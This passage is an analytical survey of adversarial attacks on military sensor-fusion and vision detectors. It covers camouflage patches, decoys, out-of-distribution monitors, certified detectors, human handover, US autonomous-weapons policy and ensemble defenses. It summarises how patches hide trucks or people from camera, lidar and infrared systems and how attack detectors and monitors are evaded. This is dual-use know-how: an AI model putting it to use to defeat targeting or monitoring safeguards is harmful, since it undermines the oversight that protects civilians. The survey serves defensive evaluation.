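Feature-level fusion, now the most common type, is in between. One network turns the camera image into lists of numbers, another does the same for the lidar data, and further layers combine the two. This usually gives the best accuracy on clean data, but a patch that disturbs the camera's numbers can also corrupt the combined result, even if the lidar recorded the object perfectly.

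Data-level and feature-level fusion also depend on aligning the two sensors' views. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists this alignment as a separate point of attack.

### One object that fools two sensors

Cao and colleagues showed that changing an object's shape can defeat a system that combines a camera and lidar, because shape affects both the picture and the scan. This challenges the long-standing argument for fusion as a defense, which assumes that an enemy can't fool every sensor at once. They used full knowledge of the fusion software to compute small dents and bulges for ordinary objects such as a traffic cone. In recorded driving scenes, two open-source driving systems missed the altered objects more than 90% of the time.

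The team then 3D-printed the objects. A real lidar on a vehicle failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both sensors, an object evaded both of them in 85% to 90% of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A crew can't reshape a truck as freely as a plastic cone, though panels and netting do change its outline.

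A single patch can hide a person from both visible and infrared detectors. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used a sheet of white aerogel, a light insulating material that shows up on the wearer's body as a white shape in the visible image and a cold shape in the thermal one. The researchers optimized only the sheet's outline, by repeatedly checking the detectors' scores. The patch made the visible and infrared detectors both miss the person 73% of the time with YOLOv3 and 69% with Faster R-CNN. Viewing angle can matter more for one sensor than for the other. In *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023), a similar patch worked from every angle in infrared, but in visible light it was fully effective only within 15 degrees of head-on.

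A cheaper method uses sunlight. Dark colors absorb more of it than pale ones, so a printed pattern warms unevenly and produces a second pattern in infrared. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) photographed colored foam boards with visible-light and infrared cameras, then trained a small network to predict the infrared image from the colors. This let them compute a single pattern designed to work in both visible light and infrared. Several of the team are at the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

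In edited images, these patches hid 58% to 75% of the objects that the detectors had found without them, while random patches hid 2% to 19%. The team also put boards 1.2 meters square on car roofs and flew drones with both cameras over them. They report that the patches worked from about 10 to 100 meters away, as long as the car was turned no more than 50 or 60 degrees from the camera. The field results don't show how often the detector missed a car within those limits.

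Long and colleagues also compared their patch with single-color boards. The boards succeeded no more than 11% of the time in either band, while the computed pattern succeeded 71.5% and 75.6% of the time. They call this a real-world test, but they also report 71.5% for edited images, so the comparison may not come from the field. They also didn't test a random pattern, which produced much of the effect in Woo and Lee's camera-only tests.

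The method works poorly at night, when an army relies most on its thermal cameras. In Long and colleagues' formula for surface temperature, color matters only through the sunlight it absorbs. At night that term is zero, so all the colors settle at the same temperature and the infrared pattern fades.

### Moving the heat away from the truck

A visible-infrared detector expects to find a truck in the same place in both pictures. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Their attack has two parts:

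1. Compute a patch that looks like rust, dried mud or another natural surface, and predict its infrared appearance from its colors.
2. Cut the object out of the infrared picture, fill the hole with background, and paste the object back slightly to one side. The largest shift is 12 pixels along each axis for small objects and 48 for large ones.

The team tested three detectors on four collections of paired images, two of which show vehicles from above. Two of the detectors, C2Former and COMO, have components designed to relate the two bands. The researchers computed each patch against COMO, then tested it on all three detectors. They counted a success only if the detector found nothing at either the original or the shifted position. Success rates ranged from 57% to 87% across the twelve combinations of collection and detector. The table gives COMO's average precision.

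| Collection | No attack | Random patch | Patch from Long and colleagues | Patch and infrared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle | 88% | 85% | 43% | 22% |
| M3FD | 86% | 85% | 61% | 29% |
| LLVIP | 93% | 91% | 82% | 26% |
| VEDAI | 86% | 74% | 64% | 33% |

On DroneVehicle, the disguised patch alone succeeded against COMO 44% of the time. Adding the shift raised the success rate to 60%, and balancing disguise and effectiveness better raised it further to 64%.

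A truck crew can't carry out the second part, because it involves editing the enemy's infrared picture. Zhu and colleagues present the shift as a model of the mismatch between two cameras that take their pictures at slightly different moments, which can happen without any attack. A truck at 60 km/h travels 83 cm in a twentieth of a second, or about 8 pixels if each pixel covers 10 cm. But the crew doesn't control the cameras' timing, and a parked truck gets no benefit. The 44% is therefore a better guide to what an enemy could do with a printed patch, although it also comes from edited images.

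The study also tested three defenses on YOLOv8, which the full attack beat 78% of the time without them. Adversarial training cut this to 52%, while cleaning the images or the network's internal signals left it at 73% or more. A developer could probably gain more by training the detector on misaligned image pairs, since the shift exploits its weakness to misalignment.

### Fooling the system through one sensor

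Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, which is normally less important than lidar for locating objects in three dimensions. They computed patches to fool six models that combine camera and lidar data. With a patch on the target object, the average detection score fell from 0.73 to 0.16. A camera-only model did only a little worse, falling from 0.96 to 0.10. The combined models failed even though the lidar data still showed the object clearly, because they had learned to rely so heavily on the camera.

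The models differed more when the patch was on the road. Two of them missed objects all over the scene, and one model's average precision dropped from 0.82 to 0.35. The other four were almost unaffected, so a developer can avoid this weakness by choosing a different design. The team also photographed three people crossing a road, with and without a printed patch, and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames with matching lidar data. The patch cut the average score from 0.67 to 0.22.

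Cameras are also the weak point when the second sensor is radar, which measures range and speed directly and works in fog and darkness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar models, two of them object detectors. The camera attacks were blurs and lens distortions rather than computed patches. Heavy vertical blur lowered both detectors' average precision by about a quarter, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by only 3%.

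Zhou and colleagues describe the detectors as fairly robust to radar attacks. But if a model performs almost as well with most of its radar data missing, the radar can't help much when the camera fails. The camera results also suggest this. Under most of the blurs, each detector's score fell to nearly the same level and then stopped falling. The team had altered only the pictures from the front camera, one of six on the vehicle. The models may therefore have missed nearly everything in front of the vehicle, with little help from the radar, and kept their performance elsewhere.

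### Decoys that match two sensors

To fool a system with several sensors, a false object has to produce signals that agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by copying cars and pedestrians from recorded scenes and inserting each copy at the same place in the camera image and the lidar data. The model accepted 342 of the 400 copies (85.5%) as real with a confidence above 0.5, including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

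Since the phantoms came from recordings of real objects, the test resembles the perfect decoy in the arithmetic above, which passes as often as the real thing. It shows that the model has no further check once the data look right, but not that an enemy could produce such data. Khan and Hasan assume a laser that projects a picture for the camera and a second device that feeds false points to the lidar, both aimed at the same spot within about a tenth of a second of each other, but they built neither device. The 85.5% figure also doesn't show how much the agreement mattered, because PointPillars, the network that makes the final detection, began as a lidar-only design and might have accepted many of the phantoms from the lidar data alone.

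Armies use simple devices to make decoys fool two kinds of sensor, such as heaters in inflatable vehicles and radar lenses on Russia's decoy drones. The wooden Patriot decoy copies only the real system's shape and color.

Each decoy copies what its makers expect the enemy to check, so a different sensor may expose it. An inflatable truck has little metal, so its radar echo is likely to be weak. A few reflectors can make the echo strong, but imitating a particular truck also requires bright points in the right places. Those places change with the viewing direction, a problem Lemeire and colleagues also had with their reflectors, and a decoy maker may not know where the radar will be. Lidar would probably help less against inflatables because it measures shape, which is the feature they copy best.

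### Checking the sensors against each other

One defense is to check whether sensors contradict each other. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines mirrors that make a car's lidar report an object where there is none. A thermal camera aimed at the same spot would record only the background temperature, contradicting the lidar. This check is less reliable on hot days, when objects and background are at similar temperatures. The paper also warns that a crude consistency check could cause dangerous false alarms.

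In the earlier example, two sensors that each recognize a real truck 90% of the time would disagree, and so raise an alarm, on 18% of real trucks and 42% of simple decoys. A disagreement therefore makes a decoy somewhat more likely, though a perfect decoy would cause no more alarms than a real truck. A system that rejected every object with conflicting signals would reject nearly a fifth of real trucks.

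A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can break the tie, though its benefit may look small in ordinary tests. *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) combined visible, thermal and event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel. Visible and thermal together reached an average precision of 83.42%, and the event camera added only a little. But the data was clean, and a third sensor could still be valuable when an enemy has fooled one of the others.

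Once the software rejects a sensor as unreliable, the model has to work without it. Developers can prepare for this by hiding one sensor's data during some of the training. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) notes that this wastes data, because if one image is missing from 60% of the pairs of infrared and visible images, up to 30% of all the images go unused. It proposes splitting those pairs and training on each image separately with the same labels.

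*ModalPatch* (2026) instead predicts a missing sensor's features from earlier frames and gives uncertain predictions less weight. Averaged over several detectors, this improved average precision by 4.70% when data dropped out 10% of the time and by 11.14% when it dropped out 30% of the time. Other systems adjust the weights continuously. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) weights thermal and visible images by how reliable they seem, and blurring either one had little effect on drone detection.

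These methods deal with missing or poor data, but a deceptive patch can be sharp, bright and well lit. A system that judges reliability by picture quality might give the patched camera more weight than a grainy thermal one. Filling in a missing sensor's data helps only after something else has identified which sensor is being deceived. Proofs haven't solved this problem for vehicles either. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists MMCert, a certified defense for models with several kinds of input, but it was tested on videos of human activities and pictures of food.

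### Motion, time and context

A deceiver who has matched every sensor at one moment still has to maintain the deception over time. A heater at a constant temperature can imitate a running engine well, but it becomes less convincing if it is still hot three hours after a real crew would have switched the engine off. Real trucks also leave tracks, and people and fuel come to them. Radar can measure a moving truck's speed, but an inflatable decoy doesn't move on its own.

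Watching a truck over time can provide stronger evidence than another snapshot. Suppose that, over a day of watching, 60% of real trucks move under their own power and 2% of decoys appear to. Seeing a truck move then favors "real" by 30 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 from two sensors. Seeing no movement is weaker evidence, favoring "decoy" by about 2.5 to 1, because many real trucks also stay parked. The enemy can respond by towing decoys at night or keeping real trucks still.

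Extra frames from the same camera add little evidence, because a decoy that looks right in one frame will probably look right in the next. If ten frames each favored "real" over "decoy" by 3 to 1 and were independent, the combined odds would be 59,049 to 1. They aren't independent, so the tenth adds almost nothing. A view from another side, or the same view after sunset, adds more. Reconnaissance drones can collect such evidence over hours, while an attack drone in the last seconds of its flight has to rely on checks made before launch.

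### When the weakest sensor decides

Extra sensors are most useful against cheap deception that copies one signature, such as a wooden launcher or a printed roof sheet, as long as each sensor can influence the answer independently. A pattern computed to fool sensors in two bands is harder to make and works under fewer conditions, as the dependence on sunlight shows. The tests give less reason to trust networks that combine sensor data early, because training rewards accuracy on clean data and does not preserve the network's ability to rely on one sensor when another is fooled.

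The rule for combining sensors should depend on how the detections will be used. Analysts searching video for hidden trucks can accept a detection from either sensor and sort out the decoys later, with more time and other evidence. A weapon that picks its own target should require both sensors to agree, because mistaking a civilian object for a target can kill people. However, an enemy can then protect a truck from that weapon by hiding it from whichever sensor is easier to fool.

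A buyer can test how much protection a fused system offers by replacing each sensor's data in turn with blank or false data and measuring what the system still detects. If removing the radar data barely changes the results, as with the two detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested, an enemy has to defeat only the camera.

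## Can a system notice deception and hand over to a person?

A system can raise an alarm when two sensors or two models disagree. It can also do so with a single model, using out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much each image differs from those the model learned from. When an image differs too much, the system withholds the model's answer and refers the image to a person. This approach suits a zebra-striped truck, because the stripes may confuse a model but a person can still recognize the truck.

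### Scoring an unfamiliar image

The extra software, or monitor, works in three steps:

1. Compute a score for how unfamiliar the input is.
2. Compare the score with a threshold that the developers set in advance.
3. If the score is beyond the threshold, abstain, which means withholding the label and passing the picture to a person.

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, but it can hide weak evidence. Many classifiers give each label a raw score and calculate confidence only from the differences between these scores. Suppose a clear picture of a truck scores 10 for "truck" and 5 for "shed", while a vague shape scores 5 and 0. The model is 99.3% confident both times. A score called energy also takes the overall level into account:

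$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Here z_k is the raw score for label k. The energy is about −10 for the truck and −5 for the vague shape. A monitor flags inputs with high energy.

Another option is to measure distance from the training images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers h, its features. If μ is the average list for the trucks in the training set and Σ describes how the numbers vary together, the squared distance is

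$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

A striped truck can score highly for "truck" and still be far from every truck in the training set.

Developers don't know what attacks the enemy will use, so they can't use those attacks to set the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes how to set it with clean images alone. Developers score clean images kept out of training, choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 2%, and set the threshold so that 2% of those images fall beyond it. The rate will stay near 2% only if clean images in the field resemble those used to set the threshold. Snow or a new camera could push it much higher.

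### Abstaining with a guarantee

In selective prediction, a model can abstain, and its error rate is measured only on the answers it gives. Suppose a model mislabels the vehicle in 100 of 1,000 pictures. If it abstains on the 200 it is least sure of, and these include 70 of the errors, its error rate falls from 10% to 30 in 800, or 3.75%. A person must then examine the 200 pictures.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows how to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers very probably stays below a chosen limit.

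Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. Instead of one label, the software outputs a list of labels that contains the correct one at least, say, 95% of the time. The developers take 999 labeled images that the model hasn't trained on and score each by how little probability the model gave to the correct label. They then find the 950th smallest score. For a new image, the software lists every label that scores no higher than that. If the list is just "truck", the system can proceed, but if it is "truck, tank" or empty, a person should look at the image.

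The guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same source as the 999, so that its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. An enemy who designs a patch to get a particular score breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also only an average, so if one detection in 1,000 is deceptive, the software can be wrong about every deceptive one and still be right 95% of the time overall.

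### 500 false alarms for 10 deceptions

Alarms are also hard to use when deception is rare, because most of them are false. Suppose a surveillance system makes 10,000 detections, 10 of them deceptive, and its monitor catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The monitor raises 9 or 10 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 is true.

Catching all 10 would barely change that ratio. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The problem shrinks when deception is common. With four decoys for every truck, the same monitor would raise 7,600 true alarms and 100 false ones if it still caught 95% of the decoys.

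The count also leaves out trucks that a patch hides completely. If the detector draws no box, a monitor that scores boxes has nothing to check. It could score whole frames instead, or boxes just below the detector's threshold, but more checks produce more false alarms.

### Strange inputs and deceptive ones

A monitor of this kind detects unusual objects, many of which are harmless, such as a burned-out bus or a combine harvester under a tarpaulin. A good decoy is made to look like an ordinary target, and the closer the resemblance, the less likely the monitor is to flag it.

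*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measured how quickly this defeats a monitor. The test moved each unusual input part of the way toward the nearest normal example, as measured by the network's features. The monitor caught 61.5% of the inputs before they were moved, 21.6% after they were moved a quarter of the way, 4.1% after half and 0.4% after three-quarters. False alarms on normal inputs stayed near 5% throughout, so at three-quarters the disguised inputs set off the alarm less often than normal ones did.

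The simulated attacker edited the features directly, which a truck crew cannot do. But a model may well rate a clean inflatable copy of a truck as more typical than a real truck covered in mud and netting. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore better suited to odd paint and garish patterns than to decoys.

### Detectors built to catch attacks

Some detectors look for signs of tampering instead of anything unusual in the input. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten they examined. Their main technique was to add a term to the function the attacker minimizes that is low when the detector does not flag the input, then search for a change that fools both the model and the detector.

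Florian Tramèr gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a detector never flags a clean image and flags every attacked image that the model gets wrong, as long as the attacker's change is no larger than ε. Anyone could then build a classifier that needs no alarm:

1. Take the image z, which an enemy may have changed by up to ε/2.
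2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the model's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original clean image is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image the search finds is at most ε from the original, so its label is also correct. A perfect detector for changes up to ε therefore implies a perfect classifier for changes up to ε/2. The search would take far too long to run, but the argument is useful for checking strong claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 13 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 11 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

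### The price of a certified alarm

A detector can come with a proof, as a classifier can. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, guarantee that the system will refuse every successful attack up to a stated size. (This Zhang is not one of those behind the radar and clothing studies.)

The proof uses the margin, the gap between the scores of the top two labels. For some networks, developers know a number L, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast the output can change as the image changes. An attack of size ε can then shift the gap between two labels by at most √2·L·ε. A successful attack must use part of that shift to erase the correct label's lead, so the wrong label can't end up ahead by more than this limit. The detector refuses every image whose margin is below the limit, which is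 about 0.14 when L = 1 and ε = 0.1.

The detector also refuses clean images that have small margins. The table gives the share of clean images refused by the certified detector on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, and by a version for ordinary networks on ImageNet. Nobody can compute a useful L for an ordinary network, so this version estimates L separately for each image, and the proof covers only some of the attacks.

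| Size of attack, ε | Clean images refused, full proof | Clean images refused, estimated L | Attacks covered by proof, estimated L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 23.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 32.8% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 53.5% | 76.3% |

The estimated version caught over 99% of the attacks in this test. Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that looked for wrong answers with the widest possible margin. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of these attempts both fooled the model and escaped the detector. Adversarial training also helps because it widens the margins of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it cut refusals of clean images at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

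These attacks are tiny, since an ε of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, measured as in randomized smoothing, allows a typical change of only 0.018 to each number in the image. A patch that covers 1% of the picture and changes each number there by 0.5 has a size of about 2.8, far above the size at which the certified detector refuses nearly everything. Even at ε = 0.1, a refusal rate of 10.5% would mean about 1,050 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 detections.

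### Seconds to decide

Zhang and colleagues let the user decide what happens after a refusal, and suggest human review for online images and a safe stop for a self-driving car. An attack drone can't stop and wait the way a car can. At 100 km/h it covers 28 meters a second, so an alarm 300 meters from the target leaves the operator about 11 seconds to notice it, study video that may be delayed or grainy, decide, and send a command. Handing over to a person works better for reconnaissance video, because the analysts who review it have much more time.

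The operator may also be out of reach. Jamming is a major reason for putting machine vision on drones, so the link is most likely to fail where the drone relies most on its software. Developers must therefore decide what the drone does when it raises an alarm and gets no reply. Attacking anyway makes the alarm useless, but breaking off lets the enemy protect a truck with strange paint and a jammer. For a weapon that picks its own targets, breaking off is the better choice, because losing a drone is far less serious than attacking a civilian bus.

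### What the person adds

People are good at recognizing objects whose patterns fool only the software. An analyst will usually recognize a patched or striped truck. But many decoys fool people too. Russian analysts reportedly mistook wooden Patriots for real ones in drone video, and a monitor that sent them the same video with a warning would have helped only if they had another way to check.

People also tend to trust a machine's advice too much, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and when it failed to report an event, they were more likely to miss the event than students without the aid. A monitor could have the same effect on an analyst, who may look less carefully at a decoy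 because no alarm has sounded.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more likely to trust it too much, although the participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

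In 2003, a US Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Nobody had tried to deceive the system, so the case shows how people handle a machine's error under pressure but not how they would handle deliberate deception.

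A system can also raise too many alarms for analysts to check carefully. At 30 seconds each, the 509 alarms in the earlier example would take an analyst more than four hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. An enemy can trigger more alarms by painting sheds and wrecks in odd patterns. If 1,000 such objects each had a 60% chance of triggering an alarm, they would add about five hours of work. The analysts could raise the threshold or dismiss alarms at a glance, but either response would make it easier for real deception to get through.

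### What US policy requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, includes failures caused by decoys, spoofing, jamming and degraded communications in its definition of "failure". It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Under this definition, a strike on a wooden Patriot decoy is arguably an unintended engagement, but failing to notice a hidden truck is not.

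The 2023 text requires testing to give enough confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from an operator. If its link to the operator is down, it can only end the attack. The services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and displays must make clear what the system will do and what the operator has to do.

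The policy does not require a person to approve each shot. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized as ambiguous. The policy sets no limit on false alarms and no minimum time for an operator to decide. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. Operators have the least time to question an alarm during such attacks.

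The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in a database of AI laws. The report must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

President Trump ordered a broader revision on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. The update must support AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and robust even outside the conditions it was built for. It does not repeat the 2023 phrase about human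 judgment. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senator asked the Pentagon how the new version would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of targeting recommendations from AI.

Oversight also takes staff. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

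## Does using different or changing models help?

The defenses described so far mostly protect a single model. An army can also run several models at once, or keep replacing the one it uses, so that a pattern designed to fool one model may fail against another. How much this helps depends on how well attacks transfer between models.

### Why attacks transfer

In the earlier example, a simple model multiplies a million input numbers by weights of 0.001 or −0.001, and shifts of 0.01 can lower its score by 10. If a second model has weights of the same size and 60% of them have the same sign as in the first, the same attack shifts 600,000 numbers in the direction that lowers the second model's score and 400,000 in the direction that raises it. The score falls by 2, which could be enough to push a truck's score below the threshold. If only half the signs matched, as they would by chance, the attack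 would do almost nothing.

Training models on the same pictures makes them more alike. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which attacks transferred better between two detectors the more training data the detectors shared.

An attack can also carry over between models that share a starting point, so adapting an open model to new pictures doesn't necessarily remove its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used a detector to design a roof patch, then adapted the detector to pictures of one street. The patch still cut the adapted detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36, but lowered the confidence of a much smaller detector of a newer design by only 0.11.

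*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transfer especially well between versions of YOLO, which it attributes to features the versions share. But patches also transferred between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in both directions.

### How well patches transfer between detectors

Early adversarial patches often failed to transfer to other models. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), an attack designed on YOLOv2 did not work against Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, and it succeeded only 10% to 14% of the time against YOLOv3. All four detectors were trained on the same image dataset, so shared training data alone doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

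Newer patches transfer better between models. Bayer and colleagues, at Fraunhofer IOSB, made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried all 280 on every detector. Patches made on larger models generally transferred better than those made on smaller models of the same family. Patches made on YOLO-NAS or RT-DETR models transferred poorly. But YOLO-NAS was more vulnerable to patches from most other families than to its own, so a model whose patches transfer poorly isn't necessarily hard to attack.

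The same institute's *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* found that splinter-style clothing patterns designed against one version of YOLOv10 also worked in simulation against four generations of YOLO. They lowered average precision by a mean of 0.37, and by 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the model. These drops are relative to random patterns in the same colors, so they measure the effect of the computed design.

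An attacker can improve a patch's transfer to other detectors by designing it against several detectors, as Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. In each row of the table, the patch was tested on a detector that was not used to design it.

| Detector under test | Detectors used to design the patch | Average precision, plain gray patch | Average precision, computed patch |
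|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN and SSD | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 and SSD | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| SSD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 56.9% | 32.1% |

Designing a patch against all three detectors lowered the average score by less than a point compared with using the best pair, so two different substitutes worked almost as well as three.

Transfer also varies with the object. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that a patch designed on Faster R-CNN cut that detector's confidence in a potted plant by 42%, RetinaNet's by 40% and YOLOv11's by 100%. Results for a stop sign were more mixed. There is less evidence for vehicles seen from above. Woo and Lee say nobody has yet verified whether their YOLOv3 results hold for other aerial detectors.

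### What an enemy can do with an open model

The clearest example comes from Gmail, which used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had also published the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked it by changing a few bytes in each file. With ten bytes changed, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against the network it was designed on, but only 35% of the time against a copy retrained from a different random start.

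The team then trained more copies and designed each attack to fool all of them. As the number of copies grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Hiding which parts of the file the network read made the attack harder, but the success rate still rose above 90% with up to 4,096 copies. So retraining an open model before using it protects well against an enemy with one copy, but much less well against an enemy with a lot of computing power.

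A defender can train a model specifically to resist attacks crafted on public models. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) did this and kept 62% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest transfer attack tested, compared with 36% for the best conventional adversarially trained model. This advantage applies against an enemy who relies on public models, not one who has recovered the fielded model from a crashed drone.

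Secrecy about defenses can also help, because an enemy who doesn't know whether an army's model is defended may design attacks on the wrong kind of substitute model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) tested nine attacks across 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks designed on undefended substitutes cut accuracy by 49 percentage points more than those designed on the best defended substitute. Against defended models, defended substitutes worked better, but the weakest of them by only about five points.

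### Three models and a vote

Suppose a drone runs three models and reports a truck if at least two detect it. A patch fools each model 30% of the time. If the models fail independently, the patch wins the vote with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

If they always fail together, the vote achieves nothing and the figure stays at 30%. Other patterns are possible:

| How the models fail | Chance that a patch that fools one model also fools a given other | Chance that the patch wins the vote |
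|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 21.6% |
| Together in half of cases, independently in the rest | 65% | 25.8% |
| Always together | 100% | 30% |
| Always exactly two at a time | 50% | 45% |

In the last row, voting does worse than using one model. This is plausible because an enemy needs to fool only two of the three models and can design a patch without regard to the third. The row also shows that measuring transfer between pairs of models isn't enough, and that testers have to count how often a majority fails on the same picture.

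Majority voting also makes a system easier to fool when an attack fools each model more than half the time. If a patch fools each of three independent models 60% of the time, it fools the majority 64.8% of the time.

A 2024 defense called "ensemble everything everywhere" takes a vote inside a single network. The network receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, and classifiers attached to different layers score each label. The defense uses the third-highest score for each label, so one or two misled layers can't make the network choose a wrong label. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, the defense kept 62% accuracy.

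Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced that to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The noise and the voting rule had hidden from the standard attack which changes would do damage. The team therefore designed its attack on a version that simply averaged the scores, and repeated each calculation many times to cancel out the noise. (An earlier version of their report overstated the damage because of a bug, and the 11% is the corrected figure.)

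*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested a combination of three attack detectors that raised an alarm if any one of them did. Attacks designed on one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Beating all three required a change about 60% larger than for the undefended network, but still too small to see. The paper also attacked a panel of 21 classifiers of handwritten digits. For every image, it found a change that made all the classifiers eligible to vote for a chosen wrong digit do so.

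Training each model in an ensemble on images altered in a different way has not solved this problem. *ATHENA* (2020) trains its models this way and can then take a majority vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks against ensembles of this type and found the ensembles less robust than expected.

Attacks on many models also take less computation than they used to. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that picks a few models at random from a large pool at each step, so enlarging the pool doesn't increase the computation per step. The patterned clothes that beat nine defenses were designed against only three versions of one detector, which suggests that the pool needn't contain every model the attacker will face.

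### Training models to fail differently

Developers can try to make the independent case in the table more realistic. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes methods that train each model on attacks against the others, or that keep the models' gradients from pointing the same way. A simple version of the second idea minimizes

$$\sum_m L\big(f_m(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{m<n} \cos\big(\nabla_x L_m,\, \nabla_x L_n\big)$$

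The first sum rewards correct answers. The second adds a penalty when a change to the image that hurts one model also hurts another, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. In the example with a million weights, the penalty would lower the share of matching signs from 60% toward 50%.

In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train three networks and average their outputs. While one network trains, the method gives extra weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the first network's answer is likely to settle the result. On CIFAR-10, the trio had 85.74% accuracy on unaltered images and 51.75% under a strong attack that used full knowledge of the networks. Six earlier methods scored between 34.70% and 47.71% under the same attack. GAL, which was designed to keep the networks' weaknesses from overlapping, scored lowest.

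Adding a fourth network gained less than two points and made training much slower. For comparison, the best single model in the Auto-ART tests kept 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The three networks were small, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an army with a fixed amount of computing power may do better with one large, well-trained model than with three small ones.

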